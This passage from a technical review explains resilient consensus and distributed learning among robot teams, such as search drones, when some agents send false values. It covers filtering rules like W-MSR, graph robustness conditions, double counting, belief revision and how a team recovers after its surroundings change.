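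### Discarding the extremes

Methods that work at the minimum connectivity usually require each agent to know the whole communication graph and do a lot of computing. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a much cheaper rule, W-MSR, for agents that know only their neighbours' values and a number F, the most false neighbours they expect to have. It builds on a method that Dolev and colleagues published in 1986 for teams in which everyone hears everyone. At each step, an honest agent does the following:

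1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

In an example with five fully connected agents and F = 1, four agents are honest and hold 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the fifth sends 10. The agent at 0.4 discards 10, the highest value it receives, and 0.2, the lowest. With equal weights, it averages 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and moves to 0.5. Averaging all five values would have moved it to 2.34. The agents at 0.5 and 0.6 also end up at 0.5. The agent at 0.2 receives no value below its own, so it discards only the 10 and moves to 0.425.

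W-MSR never moves an honest agent's value outside the range of the current honest values, as long as that agent has at most F false neighbours. If the agent kept a value higher than every honest one, it would also have discarded F values at least as high, so it would have at least F + 1 false neighbours, which exceeds the limit. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds on any graph. In consensus terms, W-MSR always has validity, meaning that any agreed value is an allowed one. Whether it also has liveness, meaning that the agents reach agreement, depends on the graph.

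The protection also depends on setting F correctly. If two of the five agents send 10 and the honest ones hold 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, then with F = 1 the agent at 0.4 discards only one of the 10s and moves to about 3.6. Setting F = 2 would protect it, but an agent that discards more values needs more neighbours.

### False values inside the honest range

W-MSR guarantees that the result lies within a range, but the result can still be some way from the honest average. In the example, that average is 0.425, but the four honest agents settle at 0.5 because three of them discarded the honest 0.2 along with the liar's 10. If the liar sends −10 instead, they settle at about 0.37. So a liar still influences the outcome even when the others discard every message it sends.

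A liar can also send a plausible value that the others don't discard. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1, one of them malicious, and note that it could steer the team to any value in that range by holding that value. This doesn't happen on every graph. If the fifth agent in the team of five holds 0.6, the others soon cluster below 0.6, so they discard its value as the extreme one and settle at about 0.51.

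No algorithm removes this problem completely. Pirani and colleagues observe that an agent can falsify its starting value and then follow every rule, and nobody can detect this because only that agent knew the true value. The harm depends on how widely the honest values vary. If five honest thermometers read between 14.8 and 15.1 degrees, a false reading within that range hardly matters, but a false estimate of the walker's position can matter a great deal if it falls between honest drones' estimates that are a kilometre apart.

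*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) shows why confining the liar to a range is still useful by comparing W-MSR with a simpler rule. Under W-MSR, the range of the honest agents' values can shrink but never grow or move outside its starting limits. Under the simpler rule, each agent ignores any value more than a fixed distance from its own. A liar could then wait until the honest agents had nearly agreed, keep its own value just within that distance of theirs, and slowly lead them to any value.

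Filtering each coordinate of a position separately can send agents outside the region between the honest ones. For example, it could send three honest drones at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) to (3, 3), which is within the honest range on both axes but outside the triangle between the drones. This is a failure if the ground outside the triangle is unsafe. Agents can instead move towards a point that lies within the region between the honest positions, whichever F positions are false. According to the survey by Pirani and colleagues, (F + 1)(d + 1) positions guarantee such a point in d dimensions, so with one liar an agent needs six positions in two dimensions and eight in three.

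### Why connectivity isn't enough

Suppose the six drones add links between A and D, B and E, and C and F, while each group of three stays fully connected. The graph's connectivity is then 3, which meets the classical limits for one liar. The western drones all start at 0, the eastern drones all start at 1, and everyone uses W-MSR set to tolerate one liar (F = 1). Drone A receives 0 from B, 0 from C and 1 from D. It discards the 1 as extreme and stays at 0. Every other drone likewise discards the one value that differs from its own, so the team never agrees, even though every drone is honest and every link works. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents, a connectivity of 5 and F = 2 that stalls in the same way.

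The trouble is that no drone has enough neighbours in the other group to believe them. LeBlanc and co-authors measure this with three definitions:

- A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one agent in it has at least r neighbours outside it.
- A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one of the groups is r-reachable.
- A graph is (r, s)-robust if every such pair of groups passes at least one of two tests. Either all the agents in one of the groups have at least r neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least s agents with r neighbours outside their own group.

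The graph with three crossing links is only 1-robust. Adding a link between A and E makes it (2, 2)-robust. A now receives two 1s, discards one and moves its value towards the other. If A is malicious and does not move, E moves instead, because it receives 0 from both A and B. The parameter s matters because, if only one node had enough links to the other group, that node might be malicious.

The drones can't reach agreement on the same graph if A is Byzantine, because A could tell B and C that its value is 0 and tell D and E that it is 1. The western drones would then see only one 1 each and the eastern drones at most one 0, so neither group would change its values. If every drone had links to all but one of the others (12 links in total), the team could tolerate any one Byzantine member.

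The general conditions for W-MSR on a fixed graph are:

| False agents | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| At most F malicious in the whole team | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust |
| At most F malicious among any honest agent's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust | (F + 1)-robust |
| At most F Byzantine, in total or among any honest agent's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust | (F + 1)-robust after removing the Byzantine agents |

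For Byzantine agents, the condition in the last column is also sufficient, but checking it requires knowing which agents are Byzantine. The (2F + 1) condition guarantees in advance that it holds. For malicious neighbours, the sufficient condition is stronger than the necessary one. LeBlanc and colleagues show that it can't simply be relaxed to 2F-robustness, because for every F some 2F-robust graph fails.

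Counting false agents per neighbourhood allows a large team to contain more of them in total. A team of a hundred drones could include ten that send false values and still meet the condition for F = 1, provided that no honest drone has two of them as neighbours. An attacker who can choose which drones to compromise would try to pick two that neighbour the same honest drone.

### Dense graphs and failing links

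Filtering protects a team by ignoring some of its messages, so the team needs redundant messages. The six drones have none between west and east when C–D is the only link. If the west holds 0 and the east holds 1, C discards D's value and D discards C's. Plain averaging would have brought the two sides to agreement over that link. The filter partitions the team instead, and no radio test would reveal this because the link still carries messages.

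Lost messages can stall an agent even in a dense graph. In the team of five, suppose the agent at 0.4 misses the messages from 0.5 and 0.6. It receives only 0.2 and 10, discards both, and stays at 0.4. A jammer can therefore prevent agreement without blocking every message. But as long as F is right, lost messages don't push an honest agent's value outside the honest range.

One response is to find graphs that reach a given robustness with as few links as possible. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) proves that any r-robust graph needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links, and constructs graphs with exactly that many. By the (2F + 1) condition, tolerating one false neighbour per agent takes at least 5 agents and 9 of their 10 possible links. Tolerating two takes at least 9 agents and 30 of 36 links, and tolerating three takes at least 13 agents and 63 of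 78. As F grows, the share of possible links needed approaches three quarters. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) extends the constructions to (r, s)-robustness.

These graphs save energy and airtime but have no links to spare. A team of five with 9 links is no longer 3-robust if it loses any one of them. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust graph stays at least (r − k)-robust if each agent loses up to k incoming links. To stay 3-robust when any agent may lose two incoming links, a team can therefore start from a 5-robust graph, which requires at least nine agents and 30 links instead of five agents and 9 links.

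In larger teams, each agent needs only a fixed number of neighbours. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, arrange agents in a ring where each one listens to the k agents before it, and prove that the graph is at least k/2-robust, rounded up, whatever its size. Listening to five others is therefore enough for F = 1. The agents don't have to stand in a circle, but each must stay within range of the five it listens to. A team can also grow one agent at a time, since LeBlanc and colleagues show that an (r, s)-robust graph stays (r, s)-robust if each newcomer listens to at least r + s − 1 existing members.

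Checking the robustness of a graph that nobody designed is much harder. The problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every graph. Checking directly requires going through every pair of groups, about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and 100 trillion for 30. Moving robots would have to repeat this as they changed position. Some researchers instead control the robots' movements to keep the graph's algebraic connectivity high. This is an eigenvalue that is quick to compute, and r is at least half of it, rounded up. Lee and Panagou consider such lower limits too loose for many graphs. For instance, in a ring where each agent hears several others on each side, the eigenvalue approaches zero as the ring grows, although the robustness stays the same.

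### Robustness that comes and goes

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR still reaches agreement if the graph is robust enough at least once in every c steps, for some fixed c. In their simulation of 14 agents, one of them malicious, they removed about half the links in nine steps out of ten, which slowed agreement but didn't prevent it. This condition is similar to joint connectivity for plain averaging, but stricter, because all the links that make the graph robust have to work in the same step.

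A weaker condition is enough if agents remember recent messages and filter them together. Pirani and colleagues describe work on flocking robots in which the links that appear over a bounded period only have to form a (2F + 1)-robust graph when combined. The same work includes a control policy that achieves this for robots patrolling a perimeter. The hillside drones might meet the condition with flight plans that keep bringing together different pairs from the two halves. The drawback is that some of the remembered values are out of date.

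Relaying over several hops gives agents more values to filter without new radio links. In the graph with three crossing links, A could hear about E through both B and D, and about F through both C and D. A false relay can alter everything that passes through it, so A has to consider the routes the values took and discard only as many extreme values as the assumed number of false agents could have forged. No single drone could have forged all the 1s that A now receives, so A keeps at least one and moves. Relaying uses more airtime, and each hop adds a message that a jammer can block.

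Designers can also make a few agents so secure that the rest treat them as honest. Lee and Panagou object that trusted agents, relaying and changing graphs only lower the level of robustness required, so a team still needs a robust graph of some kind.

### Finding the liar

A team that could identify the agents sending false values could ignore only those agents and keep the honest values that W-MSR discards. Pirani and colleagues describe a way to do this for malicious agents. The averaging rule and the graph are known, so an observer can work out which set of malicious agents would explain the values it has seen. With connectivity of at least 2F + 1, almost any choice of weights lets every agent recover all the true starting values within as many steps as there are agents.

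In an example with six agents, the fourth agent subtracts 8 from its value in one step and 12 in the next. Every other agent has at least three separate routes to the first agent. After seeing three sets of values, the first agent finds that only a lie by the fourth fits them, and it recovers all six starting values. The second agent has only two separate routes to the sixth. The values the sixth agent sees fit either a lie by the fourth agent or a different lie by the fifth, so it cannot tell which of them lied.

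This result assumes a fixed network, and intermittent links undermine it. Suppose C holds 0, D holds 2, and each should move halfway towards the other. C expects D to report 1 next. If C's message is lost, an honest D stays at 2, and C cannot tell it from a malicious D that ignores the rule. D could report which messages it received, but a malicious D could falsely report losses. C can still gather evidence over many messages. If the link normally loses one message in ten and D claims to have missed four in ten, either the link has got worse or D is lying. C cannot detect a malicious D that claims no more losses than the link really has.

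In a sparse network, wrongly accusing one participant can disconnect others. If the six drones cut off an honest D because of a run of lost messages, they also cut off E and F. Lee and Panagou mention recent work that isolates detected agents to reduce the connectivity a team needs, but this reduction depends on the detector being right.

### When only some agents need to agree

The classical limits apply when all honest agents must agree, but many tasks require only some of them to coordinate. For example, only the drones attached to the rescue sling need to agree on when to lift it, and it does no harm if a drone across the valley has the wrong time. *IBGP* (Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls this the imperfect Byzantine generals problem, and argues that agreement across the whole team is often unnecessary in such cases and can be inefficient.

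The saving can be large. For 100 agents to agree when 10 of them are Byzantine, the network across the whole team must have a connectivity of at least 21. If a task needs only four agents, and at most one of them is Byzantine, those four can agree by exchanging messages over the six direct links between them, whatever the state of the rest of the network.

But the team has to choose the four without knowing which participants send false values. If it picks them at random from the 100, the chance of including two or more that do is about 5%. A larger group would be safer but would need more links. The risk is much higher than 5% if an attacker can influence the choice, for instance by jamming honest candidates until only false ones respond.

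## How shared beliefs become wrong or contradictory

Drones can sensibly average two estimates of the wind speed, but they cannot do the same with two reports of where the walker is, because there may be nobody halfway between the north gully and the south wood. To find the walker, the drones have to work out which of several reports is true, and agreeing helps only if they agree on the right one.

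### Learning which hypothesis is true

Suppose the walker is in one of four quarters of the hillside. One drone's sensor can tell only east from west, and another's can tell only north from south. Neither can find the right quarter alone, but together they have enough information. Distributed hypothesis testing is the problem of getting every agent in such a group to identify the true hypothesis from a fixed list. *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate, 2014) analyses a two-step rule for this problem, using an example with the same structure.

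Each agent i holds a probability q_i(θ) for every hypothesis θ. When it makes an observation, it first applies Bayes' rule:

b_i(θ) ∝ (chance of this observation if θ is true) × q_i(θ)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. It sends them to its neighbours, then takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities it has received and its own:

log q_i(θ) = Σ_j w_ij log b_j(θ) + constant

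The weights add up to 1, and the constant again rescales the result. With two hypotheses and equal weights, an agent at odds of 4 to 1 and an agent at even odds both move to 2 to 1. Sending beliefs also uses less airtime than sending raw readings. In the example, a raw reading of 100 numbers could take 800 bytes, while a belief over four hypotheses took 32.

Lalitha and colleagues prove that every agent's belief in the truth approaches 1, with probability 1, under three conditions. For any two hypotheses, at least one agent must be able to tell them apart. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from every agent to every other. And no agent may start by giving any hypothesis a probability of zero, because zero stays zero. The belief in a false hypothesis θ then shrinks exponentially at the rate

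K(θ) = Σ_i v_i D_i(θ)

D_i(θ) measures how strongly agent i's observations count against θ on average, and v_i is the agent's influence, which depends on the weights. In the example, the first agent gives its own belief a weight of 0.9 and the second gives its own 0.6, so their influences are 0.8 and 0.2. Only the second agent's observations can tell north from south. If the second agent would need 10 steps alone to cut its belief in the wrong half tenfold, it needs 50 in the team. The first agent also learns which half is correct, which it could not have done alone.

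Averaging beliefs with an uninformed neighbour can even stop an agent from learning. When Lalitha and colleagues removed the link from the second agent to the first, the first stayed permanently at even odds between north and south. The second kept averaging its belief with the first's at equal weights, which halved the second agent's accumulated evidence on that question at every step. Its belief wavered and never settled, although it was receiving all the information it needed.

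*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) avoids this by dropping the averaging. Each agent keeps a private belief based only on its own observations. For each hypothesis, it takes the lowest of that private belief, its previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get its new shared beliefs. If one agent can rule out a hypothesis, every agent it can reach therefore rules it out too, at least as fast as the best-informed agent could alone. In the one-way example, the second drone would find the right quarter.

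### Learning over failing links

Random link failures slow learning but need not prevent it. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, prove this for a rule that averages the probabilities themselves instead of their logs. The full graph must be strongly connected, and every agent must give its own belief some weight. Each link may fail with the same fixed probability at every step, as long as failures are independent from one step to the next and don't depend on what the agents observe. The chance that the whole graph is connected must also never fall below some fixed minimum. Several links may fail together, so interference that hits all the eastern drones at once doesn't break the guarantee, provided that failures at the next step are independent of it.

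If a ridge blocks C–D for longer, joint connectivity is enough for Mitra and colleagues' minimum rule, as it is for plain averaging, provided that the combined links make the graph strongly connected. Parasnis and colleagues' more general theorem allows arbitrarily long spells of poor contact if periods of good contact keep recurring. *Inaccuracy rates for distributed inference over random networks* (2022) extends the analysis of log-averaging to random links and weights. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) proves that the agents can still all learn the truth if their rules for combining beliefs differ and change over time.

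These theorems describe where beliefs end up after unlimited observations, but a search that lasts an hour may end well before beliefs reach that point. The theorems also assume that each observation comes from the true state of the world and that this state does not change.

### One report counted twice

Suppose drone A glimpses something red in cell 40, and its report raises the odds that the walker is there from even to 3 to 1. A sends the report to B and C, and B passes it on to C. If C treats the two messages as separate sightings, it multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1. Its confidence rises from 75% to 90%, although A saw the object only once and neither drone sent false information.

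Loops in the network make double counting worse. If A, B and C repeatedly exchange their odds and each multiplies all three together, each is at 3 to 1 after the first exchange, 27 to 1 after the second and 19,683 to 1 after the third. Resending messages in case some are lost creates even more copies.

The exact remedy is to track where each report came from. A labels its observation "A, look 17", and C ignores any report whose label it has already counted. But the lists of labels grow, and once B has merged several reports into one belief, C can't separate them. Most learning rules do merge them. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) explains that log-averaging rules assume agents treat a neighbour's current belief as a summary of everything that neighbour has observed. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) compares such rules, which overwrite a single belief and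 keep no record of how information travelled, with the best a decentralised team could do. These rules save memory and messages, but they always perform worse in the paper's worked comparison.

Log-averaging prevents runaway confidence. If C averages two copies of a 3-to-1 report, the result is still 3 to 1. With equal weights, A, B and C all settle at about 1.4 to 1, or 59%. But two independent reports of 3 to 1 also average to 3 to 1, when they should combine to give 9 to 1. This matters little if the drones only need to pick the most likely cell, since all the log-odds shrink in the same proportion. It matters more if the drones must reach 95% confidence before they call in the rescuers.

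For estimates such as positions, the corresponding method is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It combines estimates x_a and x_b, whose uncertainties in every direction are recorded in the matrices P_a and P_b:

P⁻¹ = ω P_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_b⁻¹

x = P (ω P_a⁻¹ x_a + (1 − ω) P_b⁻¹ x_b)

The agent chooses ω, between 0 and 1, to make the result as precise as possible. Suppose one drone knows the walker's east–west position to within 10 metres and the north–south position to within 30, while another knows east–west to within 30 and north–south to within 10. If their errors were independent, the combined estimate would be good to 9.5 metres in both directions, whereas covariance intersection gives 13.4. But if the two estimates are copies of one report that is good to 10 metres, the formula for independent errors wrongly gives 7.1, while covariance intersection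 still gives 10. Covariance intersection never overstates the precision of the result, however much the two sources overlap, as long as neither input was overconfident.

### Conclusions that go out of date

During a partition, both halves of a team can reason correctly and still reach incompatible conclusions. Suppose the western drones search cell 40 thoroughly and put the odds that it is clear at 1,000 to 1. The C–D link then fails, and the walker enters the cell. D sees a figure there, which is 20 times more likely if the walker is present than if the cell is clear. When the link returns, the team multiplies the evidence and gets odds of 50 to 1 that the cell is clear. The merged belief is wrong because the two sets of evidence describe different moments.

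Time stamps help if they record when a drone made the observation. If they record when the message was sent, B might relay an old observation of the cell just after D's sighting and make it seem the newest. Even with correct times, drones should not always prefer the newest report, because old evidence about fixed features, such as whether a stream crosses cell 40, is as good as new evidence.

An ordinary learning rule reacts slowly to change even when every link works, because its evidence piles up without limit. After 1,000 observations that each favour "clear" by 2 to 1, it takes 1,000 equally strong observations the other way to bring an agent back to even odds. Adaptive social learning, a method by Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2021), discounts old evidence before adding new evidence and combining it with neighbours' beliefs. In one form, each agent calculates

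new log-odds = (1 − δ) × old log-odds + log-odds from the new observation

With δ = 0.1, the same run of observations never takes the odds above 1,024 to 1, and after the walker moves in, seven contrary observations make "occupied" the more likely answer. With δ = 0.01, it takes 69. A larger δ also makes the agent easier to fool with a run of misleading observations, because it effectively remembers fewer observations. As 1/δ grows, the reaction time rises roughly in proportion and the chance of error falls exponentially. A team searching for a moving walker needs a larger δ than a team mapping streams.

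If the western drones also apply the discount while no reports arrive, their beliefs about the east drift back towards even odds during a partition, which seems right for beliefs about anything that can move.

### False evidence

With log-averaging, one liar can shift an agent's belief much further than with ordinary averaging. Suppose an agent and one honest neighbour both give the truth a probability of 90%, and a second neighbour falsely reports one in a billion. With equal weights, log-averaging reduces the agent's belief in the truth to 0.4%, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves would reduce it to 60%. If the liar reports exactly zero, log-averaging permanently reduces the agent's belief in the truth to zero. The unprotected minimum rule is at least as vulnerable, since it always adopts the lowest value.

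*Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) assumes a worst-case attacker, whose Byzantine agents know the graph, the algorithm, every honest agent's estimates and the contents of all messages. One of its defences compares hypotheses in pairs. If f is the number of Byzantine agents to tolerate, then for each pair an agent discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' values, much as in W-MSR, and averages the rest with its own evidence. To test whether a network is suitable, one removes the Byzantine agents and any f incoming links of each honest agent. Whichever links are removed, information from one remaining group must still reach every honest agent, and that group must be able to identify the truth from its own observations.

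Mitra and colleagues trim beliefs in the same way before applying their minimum rule. Trimming requires an agent to have at least 2f + 1 neighbours, of which at most f are Byzantine. An agent with fewer neighbours relies on its own observations.

Their condition treats the agents that can tell two given hypotheses apart for themselves as witnesses. Every group of non-witnesses must contain an agent with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group, so that knowledge can spread outwards from the witnesses. Unless every agent is a witness, there must be at least 2f + 1 witnesses, so tolerating one liar (f = 1) requires three. A computer can check the condition in polynomial time, an advantage over r-robustness. The six drones meet the condition only if A and B are both witnesses, because A and B have only two neighbours each.

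An honest drone also counts towards f if a decoy fools its camera, because its reports are just as false. If the decoy fools every drone that sees it, no rule for combining their messages can correct the error.

Tampering can also corrupt reports as they pass from agent to agent. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) studies yes-or-no reports that can flip at each relay or get lost on the way. Suppose each relay changes "no" to "yes" 2% of the time and "yes" to "no" 1% of the time. After 100 relays, 68% of reports that began as "yes" arrive as "yes", but so do 63% of those that began as "no". A receiver that knows the error rates can tell these cases apart if enough reports arrive, but one that doesn't know them can't tell whether a surplus of "yes" comes from the original reports or the relays. The paper proves that, as the chains get longer, such a receiver's belief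 returns to where it started, however many messages it receives. In that case, collecting more reports can't replace shorter routes or a signed copy of the original.

It may also be better to remove a false source than to counter it with a true one. *Who should fight the spread of fake news?* (Riazi and Livan, 2024) simulates a network that uses the log-averaging rule and adds sources that always promote one hypothesis. Adding a source that promoted the truth sometimes backfired, whereas some targeted strategies similar to banning an account were quite effective. In the version with central sources, agents mostly listened to sources they already agreed with, as people on social media tend to, but drones need not be designed to do this.

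### How a small anomaly tips a large team

To save airtime, agents may share only their conclusions. In *An Investigation of the Vulnerabilities of Scale Invariant Dynamics in Large Teams*, Glinton, Scerri and Sycara (2011) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether a single fact was true. There were 50 sensors, each right only 55% of the time. Agents had four neighbours on average and could tell them only "true", "false" or "unknown". Each agent announced a conclusion once its confidence passed a threshold, and its neighbours updated their beliefs according to how much they trusted it.

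*Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, gives an example in which agents announce a belief once their confidence in it passes 0.80. After nine sensor readings, several agents are at 0.79. A tenth reading pushes one of them over the threshold, and it announces "true". Even if a neighbour at 0.79 thinks such announcements are right only 60% of the time, hearing this one raises its confidence to 0.85, so it announces "true" as well. The rest of the network then does the same. An agent that receives "true" can't see how much evidence supports it, and much of that evidence may be the same tenth reading.

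If agents trust each other too little, conclusions don't spread, and if they trust each other too much, a single message persuades anyone. Earlier, Glinton and colleagues found that teams were most accurate at an intermediate level of trust, where the chance of a cascade reaching c agents is proportional to c^(−3/2). A cascade of 100 agents is then 1,000 times rarer than a cascade of one. The 2011 paper shows that this same level of trust makes a team easy to mislead.

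Glinton and colleagues calculate that just before a large correct cascade in a random network, about 33% of agents are one message away from the right conclusion, but 25% are one message away from the wrong one. They estimate that swaying fewer than 50 of the network's 1,000 agents would reverse the outcome. The calculation assumes that each earlier cascade involved only one agent and that the network has no loops.

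In 1,000 simulated runs with one false reading at a random sensor, an attack at a random moment almost never succeeded. An attack when the team was on the verge of a decision succeeded in 95% of runs on scale-free networks (where a few hubs have very many neighbours), 83% on small-world networks (mostly local links with some long-range ones) and 63% on random networks. In a separate search, the simulation was paused at each step to try false readings at every pair of sensors. In almost every run near the accurate trust setting, there was a step at which false readings at two sensors misled more than half the team.

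Agents that always reported the wrong answer also did damage. On a scale-free network, 60% of the team still reached the right conclusion when a random 10% of agents were false in this way, but under 10% did when the false agents were the best-connected 1%. Random networks kept working until about 6% of agents were false, then failed abruptly. Attackers that knew only their own neighbourhood did as much harm as those that knew the whole network.

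Glinton and colleagues point out that these shares are far below the one third that Byzantine agreement can tolerate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Byzantine agreement methods use extra messages to catch liars, while the modelled team had no defence. The model also covers only one fact, and its sensors are barely better than chance. More accurate sensors would probably widen the narrow margin between the right and wrong cascades. The results are still a good reason to send the evidence along with the conclusion and to protect the hubs.

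### When no possible world is left

Contradictions are easiest to see in logic. Alshammari and Bennis represent an agent's knowledge as the set of worlds it still considers possible. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of them. In their example, three cells in a row are each black or white, which gives eight possible worlds. The real one is white, black, white. An agent in the first cell sees that the cell is white, which leaves four worlds.

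If a second agent truthfully reports that the third cell is white, the first agent is left with two possible worlds, including the real one. A false report that the cell is black also leaves two worlds, so the first agent seems to itself to have learned just as much, but the real world has been eliminated. A later message that the cell is white then eliminates the remaining two. By definition, the agent knows any statement that is true in every remaining world, and when no worlds remain, every statement meets that condition. The agent therefore knows both that the second cell is black and that it is white, and can no longer use its knowledge to choose an action.

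Strictly speaking, an agent can't know something false, and many logics of knowledge require the real world to remain among those the agent considers possible. False messages therefore damage an agent's beliefs, although Alshammari and Bennis use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably.

An agent needs some way to reconsider possible worlds it has ruled out. Minimal revision accepts the new message and changes as little else as possible. How an agent does this affects which beliefs it still has after a correction. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) examines principles for repeated revisions, including the principle that a message should have no lasting effect once a later one contradicts it. It shows that full-meet revision, a very cautious method, violates this principle. Suppose a drone believes that cells 40 and 41 are clear. A false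 message says that cell 40 is occupied, and full-meet revision keeps only that message. After a correction, the drone again believes that cell 40 is clear, but it has lost its belief about cell 41.

An agent can also merge several neighbours' beliefs at once. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) describes a method that picks the possible worlds with the fewest total disagreements with the neighbours. If two neighbours say that cell 40 is clear and one says it is occupied, the agent accepts that it is clear. If the neighbours are evenly split, both worlds stay possible. On a simple question like this, the method amounts to majority voting, and it goes wrong if the two matching reports are copies of a single report.

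Weighting reports by evidence avoids an empty set of possible worlds, because a world's probability can become tiny without reaching zero. Three careful observations then outweigh one brief one. But agents must report their weights honestly and their reports must be independent, so the method is still vulnerable to double counting and to agents that make false claims with high confidence.

An agent can also record "unknown" and look again. *A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs* (2016) simulated agents that could remain neutral about a statement. Random pairs of agents merged their beliefs only if those beliefs didn't conflict too much. Agents that combined this with direct evidence converged much better than agents that used evidence alone. For cell 40, "unknown" means one more flight over the cell, which is a small loss compared with missing the walker. It would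 help to record whether the cell is unknown because nobody has looked or because two reports conflict, since a conflict may also be a sign of tampering. Where a second look is impossible, the agent has to decide by the weight of the evidence.

### Which beliefs a network can settle on

Agents that keep revising their beliefs as they hear from one another may all agree in the end, but the belief they share may be wrong. *BeliefFlow* (Schwind and colleagues, 2024) models agents that hold logical beliefs and influence one another along one-way links. At each step, one agent hears from another and revises its beliefs. Some agents may be more sceptical than others. The paper proves that if the graph is strongly connected, all agents reach the same belief after finitely many steps, whatever the order of the messages.

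In AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026), Schwind describes a follow-up from the same year. If all the starting beliefs are compatible, the only possible outcome is all of them combined. For example, if one agent believes there is a train strike and another believes that a strike would crowd the buses, everyone ends up expecting crowded buses. If the starting beliefs conflict, several outcomes may be possible, and which one occurs depends on the order of messages and how sceptical the agents are. The follow-up shows exactly which outcomes can occur, given the starting beliefs and the graph. Checking whether a particular outcome can occur has no higher computational complexity than ordinary reasoning about belief revision.

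In this model, unlike in distributed hypothesis testing, the team receives no new observations that could correct its beliefs. If the western drones start out believing that cell 40 is clear and the eastern drones believe it is occupied, reaching agreement doesn't show which side was right. The analysis can still show in advance whether a particular false belief could take over, but it requires knowing the whole graph, which changes as drones move.

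The 2024 paper also shows how to find the smallest set of agents an outsider must control to impose a chosen belief on everyone. The calculation uses the shape of the network and takes polynomial time. A defender who knows the network's shape can use the same calculation to decide which agents to protect first.

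## A simulated test of recovery after an abrupt change

A false belief does less harm if the team corrects it quickly. Alshammari and Bennis simulated a team correcting its beliefs after its surroundings change without warning.

### Four measures of recovery

Suppose the six drones send pictures to the rescuers and correctly believe that channel 3 is the clearest of 16 radio channels. A new transmitter then starts up on channel 3, which leaves channel 7 as the best. Four times describe how the team copes:

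- Belief recovery time runs from the change until every drone believes that channel 7 is best.
- Belief durability time runs from that moment until any drone stops believing it.
- Action recovery time runs from belief recovery until every drone uses the best channel.
- Action durability time runs from then until any drone stops using it.

*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) had already proposed describing recovery and durability in the logic of knowledge. Because the four measures cover every agent, one slow drone delays the whole team's recovery.

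A designer sets a maximum for each recovery time and a minimum for each durability time. In the main experiments, beliefs had to recover within 550 steps and last for 600, and actions had to recover within another 174 and last for 436. A team that took the maximum time to recover would need 1,150 steps to meet the requirements for beliefs and 1,160 to meet those for actions. The simulation runs for only 1,100 steps after the change, so such a team can't show the required durability before the run ends.

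Alshammari and Bennis prove that checking a run against their formal specification requires examining at most 1,150 steps after the change. But their formula starts the time limit for actions at the change rather than when beliefs recover. Taken literally, it requires good actions within 174 steps of the change, while the beliefs behind those actions may take 550 steps to recover.

### From a bad prediction to a new belief

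Each agent runs the same procedure:

1. It predicts its next observation from its current belief and compares the prediction with what it observes.
2. It counts large errors. In the less noisy runs, it declared a contradiction if at least 12 of its last 30 predictions were off by more than 1.4. One odd reading therefore changes nothing.
3. After a contradiction, it explores, gathering observations that help to tell the possible explanations apart.
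4. It adds up the evidence for each explanation against each of the others, and scores an explanation by its lead over its closest rival. It stops when the best lead reaches a chosen evidence threshold.
5. It broadcasts the winning explanation and the size of its lead in a signed message, which other agents pass on. If agents announce different winners, the team adopts the one with the largest lead.
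6. Every agent uses minimal revision to fit its set of possible worlds to the winner.
7. Each agent tries out its options until the worst plausible result of one is better than the best plausible result of any other.

The evidence is a sum of log-likelihood ratios, so it builds faster when observations are less noisy. Suppose two explanations predict average rewards for an action that differ by 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation σ, each try adds an average of 0.5² / (2σ²) to the true explanation's lead. With σ = 0.5, reaching the paper's threshold of 13 takes about 26 tries. With σ = 1, reaching the lower threshold of 10 that the paper uses for noisier rewards takes about 80. The logarithms are natural, so a lead of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

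Belief recovery time is then the sum of three delays:

recovery time = detection + evidence gathering + message propagation

Information reaches every agent within as many steps as there are links on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart, which is 6 in a ring of 12. Detecting a change depends on which observations the agents happen to make. If channel 3 stayed as clear as before and channel 7 became even clearer, a drone using channel 3 would see no prediction errors and would miss the improvement unless it happened to try channel 7.

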